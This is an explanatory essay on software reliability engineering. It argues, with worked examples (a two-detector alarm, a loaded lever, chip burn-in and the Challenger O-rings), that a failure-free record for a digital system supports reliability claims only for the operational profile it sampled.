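# Why Failure-Free Operation of a Digital System in One Context Does Not Show Reliability in Another

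## What a reliability claim says, and the argument in outline

The reliability of a computer system is its ability to keep delivering the service people need from it. Engineers usually state it as a number, such as the chance of failure on each use or the expected number of failures per hour of operation. They need these numbers most for equipment whose failure can injure people, such as flight controls or nuclear reactor shutdown systems. A natural source is the system's own history, and a program that has run for years without trouble looks like a safe choice for the next job.

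How safe it is to reuse a system with a failure-free record depends on the next job. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, imagines a supplier with 100 industrial temperature sensors in the field, all running the same version of one program. Between them, the sensors have logged a little over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. They normally work in air at about 100°C. Occasionally a fault in a plant heats the air to 500°C for some hours, and the operators then shut the plant down. A new customer wants the sensor for a plant that reaches such extremes for a few hours every day. The designers allowed for those temperatures, so the new plant is within the sensor's specification, and nobody wants to change the program. The question is how much the half-million hours show about the sensor's reliability in the new plant.

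### Failures, faults and contexts

A *failure* is an event in which a system does not deliver the service required of it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues pointed out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) that a system can fail either by departing from its written specification or by obeying a specification that did not describe what people needed from it.

A *fault* is a defect in a system that causes a failure when certain inputs or states occur. (Avižienis and colleagues also use the word for causes outside the system, but the narrower sense is more convenient when the program stays the same and its surroundings change.) Until those inputs or states occur, the fault is dormant and does not appear in a failure log.

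The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divides failures into two kinds in IEC 61508, its standard for the safety of electronic and programmable equipment. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the definitions from the 2010 edition. A *random hardware failure* results from physical degradation. Identical copies degrade at different speeds, so an engineer cannot predict when a particular copy will fail, but can predict fairly well how many in a large batch will fail in a year. A *systematic failure* results from a design fault and recurs in every copy whenever its triggering conditions recur, so replacing the unit with another of the same design does not help. Software does not wear out, and the IEC counts all software failures as systematic.

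How much the supplier's half-million hours show depends on the type of failure. A hundred sensors provide a hundred separate trials of how the materials wear, but they all run the same program. Extra sensors therefore add information about design faults only to the extent that they give the program more, and more varied, inputs.

The *context* of a program is everything outside the unchanged program that affects whether it fails: its inputs, the equipment connected to it, its configuration, how long it has been running, its users, and any protections around it. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, defines the software's environment in much the same way and includes even the computer. It also counts more than what users enter as input. Whether a run succeeds can depend on data that another program left in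 memory or on the queue of other tasks waiting for the processor, so a tester who cares about such effects has to treat the data and the queue as inputs.

An *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions a system encounters in a given use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls it "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In the sensor example, the old plants and the new one fall within the same specification, but their operational profiles differ because conditions that were rare in the old plants occur daily in the new one.

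### How a fixed program can have a failure probability

Uncertainty about whether a deterministic program will fail comes from uncertainty about which inputs it will receive. The program does the same thing every time it receives the same input from the same starting state, so if it fails on an input once, it will always fail on that input from that state. Some engineers have concluded from this that statistics has no place in the study of software failures. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* answers that although the program's response to each input is fixed, which input arrives next may well be a matter of chance.

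A companion chapter, *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, illustrates this with an urn. Each time the program runs, someone writes the input on a ball and puts it into the urn. The ball is white if the program gave the right output and black if it did not. Because the program is deterministic, all balls with the same input have the same colour. After a long period of use, the urn holds many balls for common inputs and few for rare ones. Drawing a ball blindly and then putting it back is a game of chance with a definite probability of black, even though chance had no part in colouring the balls.

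Call the set of inputs and states on which the system fails its *failure region*, $F$, and write $P(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ under the operational profile. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from that profile:

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x \in F} P(x)$$

The probability of failure is the share of the profile that falls in the failure region. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, use a sum of the same form for the rate at which a single fault causes failures. Strigini and Littlewood call the corresponding probability the "size" of a fault and note that it depends on the profile. The same fault may therefore be tiny in one context and large in another, with no change to the code. Very small faults are common. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High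 Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The urn model requires the program to start each run from the same state, because state left over from earlier runs may change the chance of failure over time. It also requires somebody to notice every failure, because a missed failure is counted as a success. Daniels and Tudor have called this way of modelling software "flawed". Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the model's conditions. This answers the objection to the mathematics but leaves open how much real software meets those conditions.

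A note in IEC 61508 raises a different doubt. It says that engineers cannot accurately quantify systematic failures because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. This is a doubt about the operational profile, and Derek Jones raised a similar one on a mailing list for safety engineers when he asked whether anyone can hope to know a program's profile. Bishop (2017), in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, answered that it is possible in some highly constrained situations. In nuclear protection, for instance, a safety analysis of the plant gives the frequency of each kind of incident to which the protection system must respond. Outside such situations, Jones's doubt is serious. But it weakens the case for any reliability figure, in the old context as much as in the new, so it does not justify applying a figure from one to the other.

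(One warning about names. IEC 61508 has its own "average probability of dangerous failure on demand", which measures the share of time in which equipment is unable to act. A program that is always ready to act, and sometimes acts wrongly, could score zero on that measure and still have a substantial pfd in the sense above.)

### One program, two reliabilities

A toy example illustrates the formula. A small program reads two heat detectors, A and B, and must raise an alarm when at least one has tripped. The programmer has mistakenly written the condition as "exactly one detector has tripped". The program handles three of the four possible inputs correctly.

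| Detectors tripped | Required output | Actual output | Probability, building 1 | Probability, building 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No alarm | No alarm | 0.9801 | 0.9880 |
| A only | Alarm | Alarm | 0.0099 | 0.0020 |
| B only | Alarm | Alarm | 0.0099 | 0.0020 |
| Both | Alarm | No alarm | 0.0001 | 0.0080 |

In building 1 the detectors hang in separate rooms, and heat in one room is unrelated to heat in the other. In building 2 they hang side by side, so whatever trips one usually trips both. The failure region is the last row for both buildings, but the pfd is 0.0001 in building 1 and 0.008 in building 2, 80 times as high.

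If successive readings are independent, the program has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 readings without a failure in building 1, but only about a 1 in 3,000 chance in building 2. An owner with a clean record from building 1 could easily come to trust the program, and would probably see it fail within the first few hundred readings after moving it to building 2.

Inspecting the two buildings might not have revealed the problem to the owner either, because each detector on its own trips on 1% of readings in both places. The buildings differ only in how often both detectors trip together.

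The failure region also depends on what the user requires. Suppose a third customer wants a signal only when the detectors disagree, because this may mean one of them has broken. The same code is correct for that customer, so the failure region is empty.

### Three kinds of change

People often confuse three changes that can occur between a record and a new use. In the simplest, the same system moves to a new context, as when the alarm program moves from building 1 to building 2. The profile $P$ changes, but the failure region $F$ stays the same as long as the required service does too.

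In another case, somebody changes the system but leaves it where it is. Correcting the slip in the alarm program would change $F$ but not $P$. A correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The mailing-list post *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model* advises that any statistical assessment must start afresh once the software changes.

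In practice, the system and its context often change together. In Ladkin's example, the maker of some peripheral chips in the sensor has discontinued them, so the sensors for the new plant will contain a newer model. Whether this counts as a changed system or a changed context depends on where one draws the boundary, since the chips are part of the system if the system is the whole sensor, but part of its context if the system is only the program. Strigini and Littlewood note that organisations draw such boundaries differently, and ask only that everyone working on one system's reliability draw them in the same place.

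The unchanged system in a new context is the most instructive of these cases, because the program is the same and all the evidence about it is still true. If that evidence supports a reliability claim less strongly than before, the change of context alone must be the reason.

### The argument

The argument that it does lose its force runs as follows.

1. A reliability figure belongs to a system in a stated context.
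2. A failure-free record bounds the probability of failure only for the operational profile that it sampled.
3. To carry that bound over to another context, one needs a further principle that connects the two.
4. For physical systems, continuity and known stress factors often supply such a principle. For digital systems they usually do not.
5. So the record alone does not support a claim of reliability in the new context.

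Premise 1 follows from the formula, which gives no value for the pfd without a profile. Experience also supports it. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. Bishop and Bloomfield found more specific evidence in data on the Tropico-R telephone switch. Its mean time to failure was sometimes low even after extensive use, and they connect this with the installation of new switches, where a different configuration or pattern of use may have activated new faults. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sites may also have run different software options, in which case the software differed as well as its use.

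The size of the bound in premise 2 depends on the length of the record and the confidence required. Bishop maintains that, whatever its size, we cannot assume the bound still holds when the input profile changes.

The toy program shows why premise 3 is needed. A thousand clean readings from building 1 are the same whether the program then moves to building 2 or to a building where detector B is disconnected and the fault can never cause a failure, so no calculation on those readings alone can distinguish the two destinations. That takes information from outside the record, such as how the profiles differ or how the program behaves on inputs it has not yet received.

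Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, and the words "often" and "usually" qualify it deliberately. Continuity means that sufficiently small changes of input cause only small changes of output. A stress factor is a measurable quantity, such as load or temperature, whose increase makes failure more likely in a known way. An engineer who has tested a beam under ten tonnes can infer something about how it will behave under nine. Littlewood and Strigini hold that software generally does not allow such inferences, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and seldom from too much of any one thing. In 1993 they wrote that nobody yet knew how to characterise the "stress" of a program's environment in a way that would relate one environment to another.

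This conclusion is compatible with the system being reliable in the new context. The program may have no faults, or the new profile may avoid the failure region more thoroughly than the old one did, as it would with detector B disconnected. The conclusion is about the old record alone, which can still count together with other evidence. Safety standards allow for this under the heading "proven in use", subject to conditions on how similar the two uses must be. A supplier without that other evidence can truthfully tell a customer that the program has never failed, but cannot derive a failure rate for the customer's plant from that.

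## What a failure-free record shows in its own context

Even when a system's use does not change, a failure-free record supports only a limited claim about its reliability. Suppose a system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of $p$ and meets $n$ demands, drawn independently from one operational profile. It succeeds on each demand with probability $1-p$, so it succeeds on all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$.

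An assessor who wants to show that $p$ is no greater than some bound $b$ can ask how likely the clean record would be if the system were worse than that. The answer is less than $(1-b)^n$. Once $n$ is large enough to bring this down to 1%, a worse system could have produced the record only by a fluke, and the assessor can claim $p \le b$ at 99% confidence. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-b)}$$

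A bound of 0.001 requires at least 4,603 failure-free demands. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, had a target pfd of 0.001, according to Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

For a system that runs continuously, the equivalent of $p$ is a failure rate $\lambda$ per hour, and the chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 hours, an assessor needs the following record.

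| Confidence | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 230,000 |
| 95% | about 300,000 |
| 99% | about 460,000 |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the failure-free hours needed to support a range of targets at 95% and 99% confidence. Each tenfold improvement in the target takes ten times as many hours. If the assumptions discussed below hold, the sensor supplier's half-million hours would be enough to claim, at 99% confidence, fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours in the old plants.

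### The chance of running as long again

A confidence of 99% is not quite the same as a 99% probability that the system meets its target. Calculating that probability also requires a judgement of how plausible the different failure rates were before the record began. Bayesian statistics expresses this judgement as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it using the record.

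Littlewood and Strigini worked out what happens for an observer who starts out ignorant and treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the observer weights each rate by the chance $e^{-\lambda t_0}$ that a system with that rate would have survived so long. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the revised distribution is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is then the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over this distribution:

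$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t+t_0}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half. A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another ten years.

The same prior turns the hourly figures in the table into real probabilities, so for this observer 460,000 clean hours do mean a 99% probability that the target is met. (With separate demands, an equally flat prior saves one demand and gives 4,602.)

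Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is rather unrealistic. They chose it because a more usual way of expressing ignorance gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. So they also considered an observer with genuine beliefs about the system, who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants even odds that it will run for a million more. In one of their examples, the observer has to start with a 46% belief that it will. The 1,000 hours raise this only to 50%, so the observer had almost all of that confidence at the start.

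### A target of a billion hours

The best-known target for critical equipment, set for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this target allows about a 1 in 10 chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also object that the rule leaves out software faults.

By the formula above, an observer with no prior beliefs must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion. One copy running continuously would take about 114,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 copies would take about 114 years. Claiming the target rate at 99% confidence would take 4.6 times as long.

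In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish reliability at this level. They also considered and rejected two ways of avoiding the long wait.

One way to estimate a program's reliability is to let it fail, correct each fault and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system show that this method has diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later correction takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

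The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. If two versions each failed independently on 1 demand in 10,000, they would fail together on only 1 in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels. Where experiments are possible, their results count against it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are difficult for everybody, so a failure of one version makes a failure of the other more likely. Hatton later calculated from the same experiment that a vote among three versions would still improve reliability by a factor of 5 to 9, which is useful but far less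 than the factor of 10,000 in the two-version example.

It is easier to design a plant that does not depend on very low software failure probabilities than to demonstrate them. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that does not allow anyone to assume a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. About 46,000 failure-free demands would support that figure at 99% confidence, and a test laboratory may be able to run that many.

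### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures depend on the assumptions that the recorded inputs are representative, the demands are independent, the system does not change and somebody notices every failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the record and in the intended use must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the program displays its internal data and stops doing its normal job. Logs of normal operation would probably not contain the combination. If it occurs in 1 demand in 100 in the intended use, the pfd is at least 0.01, ten times the bound that 4,603 failure-free demands seemed to support.

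An assessor may not know what a program's inputs are. In another case, the developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

The problem is worse for software that runs for long periods. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system. A single trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system received during that run, including the timing. The log therefore contains far fewer trials than hours, and hardly any input will occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that exactly the same inputs would have to recur. This is stricter than the mathematics requires, because a sample can support inferences about inputs it does not contain. But past and future runs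 must still come from the same distribution, and it is hard to see how the client could show that.

Independence fails most obviously when a program keeps data from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. After reaching 65,535, the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong output. After 65,535 failure-free runs, the formula supports a pfd below about 1 in 14,000 at 99% confidence, even though the next run is certain to fail.

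They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. Running a thousand copies would not expose the fault sooner, because they all follow the same calendar. Together they would log 35 million hours without failure and then all fail on the same day.

Every change to the system, even a successful correction, restarts the count of failure-free hours. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. The first never failed, while the second failed ten times and had each fault corrected. Neither has a known fault left, but Daniels and Tudor would expect further failures from the second.

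If observers notice only 1 failure in 10, at random, a clean log limits only the rate of noticed failures, and the true rate may be ten times that limit. The problem is worse if whoever checks the outputs shares the programmer's misunderstanding of what the system should do, because the failures it causes will stay out of the log however long the system runs.

### When more successes lower confidence

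Assessors can seldom be certain that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao asked what a clean record is worth to an assessor who admits some doubt. Besides the pfd, their model has a second quantity $r$, the probability that the system fails again on the demand after a failure. The chance of $n$ successes in a row becomes

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-r)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $r = p$, a failure on one demand does not affect the chance of failure on the next, and the expression reduces to $(1-p)^n$. If $r = 1$, it reduces to $1-p$ for any $n$. The system then fails on either every demand in the test or none of them, so successes after the first add no evidence.

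Salako and Zhao used *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method for finding the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated prior beliefs and the observed record. In their main example, the assessor gives a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters. As failure-free demands accumulate, this lowest confidence rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the pfd is no more than 1 in 10,000, and considers three possibilities:

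- The system is good, with a pfd of 1 in 100,000, and the demands are independent (75%).
- The system is poor, with a pfd just above 1 in 10,000, and the demands are independent (20%).
- The system is equally poor, but the test demands are so alike that if it succeeds on one it succeeds on all (5%).

| Clean demands | Probability that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 40,000 | 90% |
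| 100,000 | 85% |
| 200,000 | 67% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

If the demands are independent, the first 40,000 successes nearly rule out the poor system. Even the good system would fail about five times, on average, in 500,000 such demands, so a record that long with no failures fits better with a test that cannot reveal failures.

The fall is in the lowest confidence that the stated beliefs allow, so an assessor with more definite beliefs need not lose confidence. The fall disappears if the assessor can rule out clustering, for instance because the software and its surroundings reset completely between demands. In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that it also disappears if the program may have no faults. If the good system above were fault-free, confidence would climb to about 94% and stay there. It would never reach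 certainty, because no number of successes can show whether the program is perfect or the test is unable to make it fail.

The second paper also finds that a few failures can leave an assessor more confident than none would. In an example with self-driving cars, isolated failures followed by a great many failure-free miles show that the test could reveal failures, and the assessor's confidence can then approach certainty.

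More recent work has returned to independent demands. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest chance that a program will handle its next $m$ demands correctly, given its record and the assessor's probabilities for a few ranges of the pfd. Further successes always help here because demands are assumed to be independent. Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from this assumption can have a significant effect, and that the most cautious prior for one question may not be the most cautious for another.

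### Whether such statistics suit software at all

Ladkin and Littlewood defend these methods, but only for a narrow class of programs. They say that simply plugging in the hours from a log generally does not work, and that statistical evidence alone is rarely enough. They also answer the objection that real programs store past inputs. A program that watches for a rapid rise in temperature has to store earlier readings, but one can treat the whole sequence of readings as a single input. If the program then returns to its initial state, the next sequence is a fresh trial. Many nuclear protection systems work like this. In a mailing-list thread, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, one of the two added that their paper was not advocacy and did not claim that all systems fail in this pattern. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying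 Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

Daniels and Tudor, writing in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, object that the chance of success is rarely the same on every run. They make an exception for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. For other software, they recommend disciplined development and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. As evidence, they cite the aviation software standard DO-178B and its successor, saying that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements.

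This record is impressive, but relying on it is itself an argument from past success. It also leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which count as failures in the sense used here. Littlewood and Strigini had already quantified such arguments. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 92%, far below the assurance an airliner needs.

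Ladkin replied that the examples break the model's conditions, which is true of the counter and the leap day. But an owner who has only the log cannot tell whether the conditions hold, because 65,535 clean runs look the same whether or not the program contains such a counter. Somebody has to inspect the program to find out. Ladkin accepted part of the criticism in a 2022 mailing-list post, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, calling the warning against misusing statistics apt. Littlewood and Strigini also sent the journal a letter, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

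Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, had criticized the method more broadly in an earlier exchange with Ladkin. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Leveson (2013) wrote that she knew of many counterexamples but no empirical evaluations showing that the method works in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite one industrial study in which predictions from representative tests proved accurate in later use, but one study is weak evidence for a general method.

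Leveson also observed that a package may run millions of times while some of its error-handling code runs once or never. This does not invalidate the calculation within a single context. If a situation arises in only one demand in a million, a fault in the code that handles it can add at most one in a million to the pfd. But the same fault could add much more if the software moves to a context where the situation is common, and the record contains almost no evidence about that code.

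In the same exchange, Ladkin defended the mathematics as sound but said that its assumptions mostly make it impractical for real software. Daniels and Tudor concede something similar about interlocks. The method is most credible for programs that reset between demands and have targets of around 1 failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands. For most other software, an owner cannot derive a trustworthy failure rate from years of failure-free operation, even for the plant where the software has been running.

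## Why tests of physical parts carry over further than tests of software

Engineers often test a physical part under one set of conditions and rely on it under another. A crane maker tests only some of the loads that customers will lift, and a chip maker promises that a chip will last ten years without first running it for that long. They can do this because they know how the part tends to fail, which lets them use test results to predict how it will behave under conditions they did not test. Software engineers seldom have knowledge that supports such predictions.

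### A loaded lever

In *Continuity in Software Systems*, Hamlet introduces the subject with a lever that carries a load. The lever fails if the load causes stress above the material's limit at any point.

Suppose the lever is a steel bar, half a metre long and 20 mm square, with one end clamped and the load hanging from the other. By the standard beam formula, a load of $F$ newtons causes a maximum stress of $0.375F$ megapascals (MPa). If this steel starts to bend permanently at 250 MPa, the lever can carry about 667 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult.

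The stress in a lever is *monotone* in the load: it never falls as the load rises. So a lever that can hold 600 newtons can also hold 400. If an engineer tests the lever at 600 newtons and approves it for 400, the safety factor is 1.5, which allows for a weaker batch of steel or a careless user.

If the output does not simply rise with the input, the engineer may still be able to use continuity. A function $f$ is continuous at $x_0$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

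$$|x - x_0| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x_0)| < \varepsilon$$

In other words, one can keep the change of output as small as one likes by keeping the change of input small enough. Hamlet notes that this alone does not justify a safety margin, because a continuous function can still climb very steeply between two tests. The engineer also needs a limit $K$ on the steepness, known as a *Lipschitz condition*:

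$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K\,|x - y|$$

For the lever, $K$ is 0.375 MPa per newton. If the engineer measures the stress at every 100 newtons, every load in between is within 50 newtons of a tested one, so its stress cannot exceed the nearest measurement by more than about 19 MPa. At 600 newtons the stress is 225 MPa, which is still low enough. Seven measurements are therefore enough to limit how high the stress can be at every load from 0 to 600 newtons.

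Some physical systems are harder to test. Suppose a lightly damped structure resonates at 10 vibrations per second. With damping at 1% of the critical level, shaking it 9 or 11 times per second moves it about 5 times as far as the same force applied slowly, and shaking it 10 times per second moves it 50 times as far. A tester who tried only 9 and 11 would miss the worst case. The response is continuous, but $K$ is very large near the resonance. Engineers can predict from mechanical theory roughly where the peak lies and how wide it is, so they know to search for it in small steps.

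Caulkins (2004), in *What Makes Software Special*, compares a car engine with a program. If the engine starts at 10°F and at 30°F, one can reasonably expect it to start at 20°F. But a program that works on input sets 1 and 3 may still fail on input set 2. The numbering of the input sets is arbitrary, whereas temperatures have a natural order, and Caulkins says this difference is in some sense the point. Many of the conditions that make physical products fail, such as temperature, load and speed, lie on a continuous scale. A few of the conditions that matter to software, such as file size, do too, but many do not.

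### Ageing a chip in an oven

Chip makers use heat to compress years of wear into weeks. Many of the processes that wear out a chip require atoms to cross an energy barrier, called the *activation energy* $E_a$, before they can move or react. Heating the chip gives more of them enough energy. According to the Arrhenius formula, the rate of such a process is proportional to $e^{-E_a/kT}$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature in kelvins and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

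$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{oven}}}\right)\right]$$

Take an activation energy of 0.7 eV, an oven at 125°C (398.15 K) and normal use at 55°C (328.15 K). Then $E_a/k$ is about 8,123 K, the difference between the two reciprocals is about 0.000536 per kelvin, and

$$A = e^{8123 \times 0.000536} \approx 78$$

A thousand hours in the oven therefore cause as much wear as 78,000 hours of normal use, or nearly nine years.

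Running chips at high temperature greatly reduces the testing needed to support a reliability claim. A claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 hours requires 230,000 failure-free hours. If the chips' failure rate is constant over time, running 30 of them without failure for 100 hours each at 125°C could provide the equivalent.

The calculation depends on a physical model in which the same heat-driven process causes the failures at both temperatures. The model does not hold if, for instance, damp corrodes the chips in normal use, because the oven keeps them dry and the test will not reveal the corrosion. The engineer must also know the activation energy fairly accurately, since 0.6 eV would give a factor of only 42 and 0.8 eV would give 145.

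Heat does not make design faults show up sooner. A mistake in the design of the chip's logic will cause a wrong output on the same inputs in the oven as on a desk. The same is true of a mistake in a program running on the chip, so 100 hours in the oven provide only 100 hours of evidence about the program. A faster processor would get through more inputs in that time, but those inputs would be no more like the ones in a different use.

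### Parnas on analog and digital systems

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, traced the difference to the mathematics available to engineers. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for its "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and wrote eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the software. The essay on software's unreliability, in Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, divides engineering products into three classes:

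- *Analog* systems have infinitely many stable states across a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe their behaviour well. The lever is an example.
- *Discrete*, or digital, systems have a finite number of stable states. Their designers ensure that whatever happens between those states does not matter.
- *Hybrid* systems contain both kinds of component. In a circuit with a few diodes, for example, each diode has a small number of operating states, and its behaviour is continuous within each state.

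Parnas argued that an analog system can contain no hidden surprises as long as its components stay within their normal range. Small changes of input then always cause correspondingly small changes of output. (Strictly speaking, this requires a Lipschitz condition as well as continuity.)

Before digital computers existed, discrete systems had so few states that engineers could test every one. For many hybrid systems, engineers could list the discrete states and apply continuous mathematics within each.

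Computers were the first discrete systems with very large numbers of states. Their hardware is still manageable because it consists largely of many copies of small circuits. Engineers can test one small circuit exhaustively and, because the circuits repeat, do not need to test the whole machine that way. Parnas observed that design errors in computer hardware are rare and usually occur in the parts that do not repeat.

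Software has little of the repetition found in hardware, because a programmer who needs the same operation in ten places can write it once and refer to it ten times. According to Parnas, software also has orders of magnitude more states than the non-repeating parts of the hardware, so it cannot be tested exhaustively. He adds that the functions describing its behaviour are not continuous, so the usual mathematics of engineering does not apply.

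He saw two partial remedies. Programmers can build software from small modules that they can analyse completely, but the modules may still interact in unexpected ways. They can also use mathematical logic, which can deal with discontinuous functions, but in 1985 the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program itself.

### A test at 9, a test at 11 and a failure at 10

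A few lines of code show why discontinuity makes tests less informative. The function below takes the pressure as a whole number and controls a relief valve, which should be closed below 10 bar and open at 10 bar or more.

```
def valve(pressure):
    if pressure < 10:
        return "closed"
    if pressure > 10:
        return "open"
```

At a pressure of 9 the function correctly returns "closed", and at 11 it correctly returns "open". At 10 neither condition holds, so it returns no instruction. The success at 11 is no evidence that the function works at 10, because a higher pressure does not put the program under more strain. The outputs at 9 and 11 also don't reveal the fault, since a correct program would return the same outputs.

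A careful tester who could read this code would try 10. But real faults often depend on several conditions at once, which is why Littlewood and Strigini write about combinations of events rather than stress. They add that a mechanical engineer can to some degree choose how reliable a part will be by adjusting its design and manufacture. For instance, making the lever 25 mm square would nearly halve the stress in it. A programmer can do very little of this kind, because a program has no dimension that can be increased to make it stronger.

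Some software tests do carry over to other conditions. If a web server copes with 1,000 requests per second, it will probably cope with 500 of the same kind, because they require less memory and processor time. The request rate is a stress factor for failures caused by overload, but it doesn't help predict how the server will handle a new kind of request, which may make it fail even when it is otherwise idle.

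### Which difference matters

The slogan "digital is different" combines several claims. One is that digital systems are discontinuous, so a tiny change in input can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Another is that all copies share the same design faults. A third is that digital systems have too many possible inputs and states to test them all. These claims are independent, and not all of them explain why test results fail to carry over.

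Shared design faults are common in physical products too. Caulkins compares software faults to flaws in a product's design, rather than manufacturing defects in individual items, and gives the example of General Motors pickup trucks that burned in crashes because the design put the fuel tanks outside the frame. A shared design can also be an advantage, because if one copy of a program can do a task, the others almost certainly can too.

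Discontinuity alone does not prevent test results from carrying over either. The alarm with two heat detectors is discontinuous, since a single detector can switch the output from silence to alarm, but it has only four possible inputs. A tester who tries all four will find the programmer's mistake and can repeat the tests after the correction. If the corrected alarm passes all four, its failure region is empty, so its probability of failure on demand is zero for any operational profile.

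The owner can then move the alarm to another building without knowing how often both detectors trip together, provided the alarm stores nothing between readings, has no inputs that the tester overlooked, and has to do the same job in both buildings. The hardware can still wear out. But as evidence about the design, four tests of this small digital device carry over further than seven tests of the lever, which cover only loads up to about 600 newtons.

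Testing every input soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and many programs have far more inputs.

The problem arises when there are too many inputs to test and nothing connects the tested inputs with the rest. Most large programs meet both conditions. The lever has infinitely many possible loads, but nobody needs to test them all because the tested loads are connected with the rest.

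### The *Challenger* joint

Physical parts can also fail after a good record when conditions change. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break up shortly after launch and killing all seven people on board. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without such an accident.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joint. When a booster ignited, the pressure opened a small gap in the joint within about 0.6 seconds, and the compressed rings had to spring back quickly enough to keep it sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a ring was five times more responsive at 75°F (24°C) than at 30°F (−1°C). The air at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest part of the joint was probably about 28°F (−2°C).

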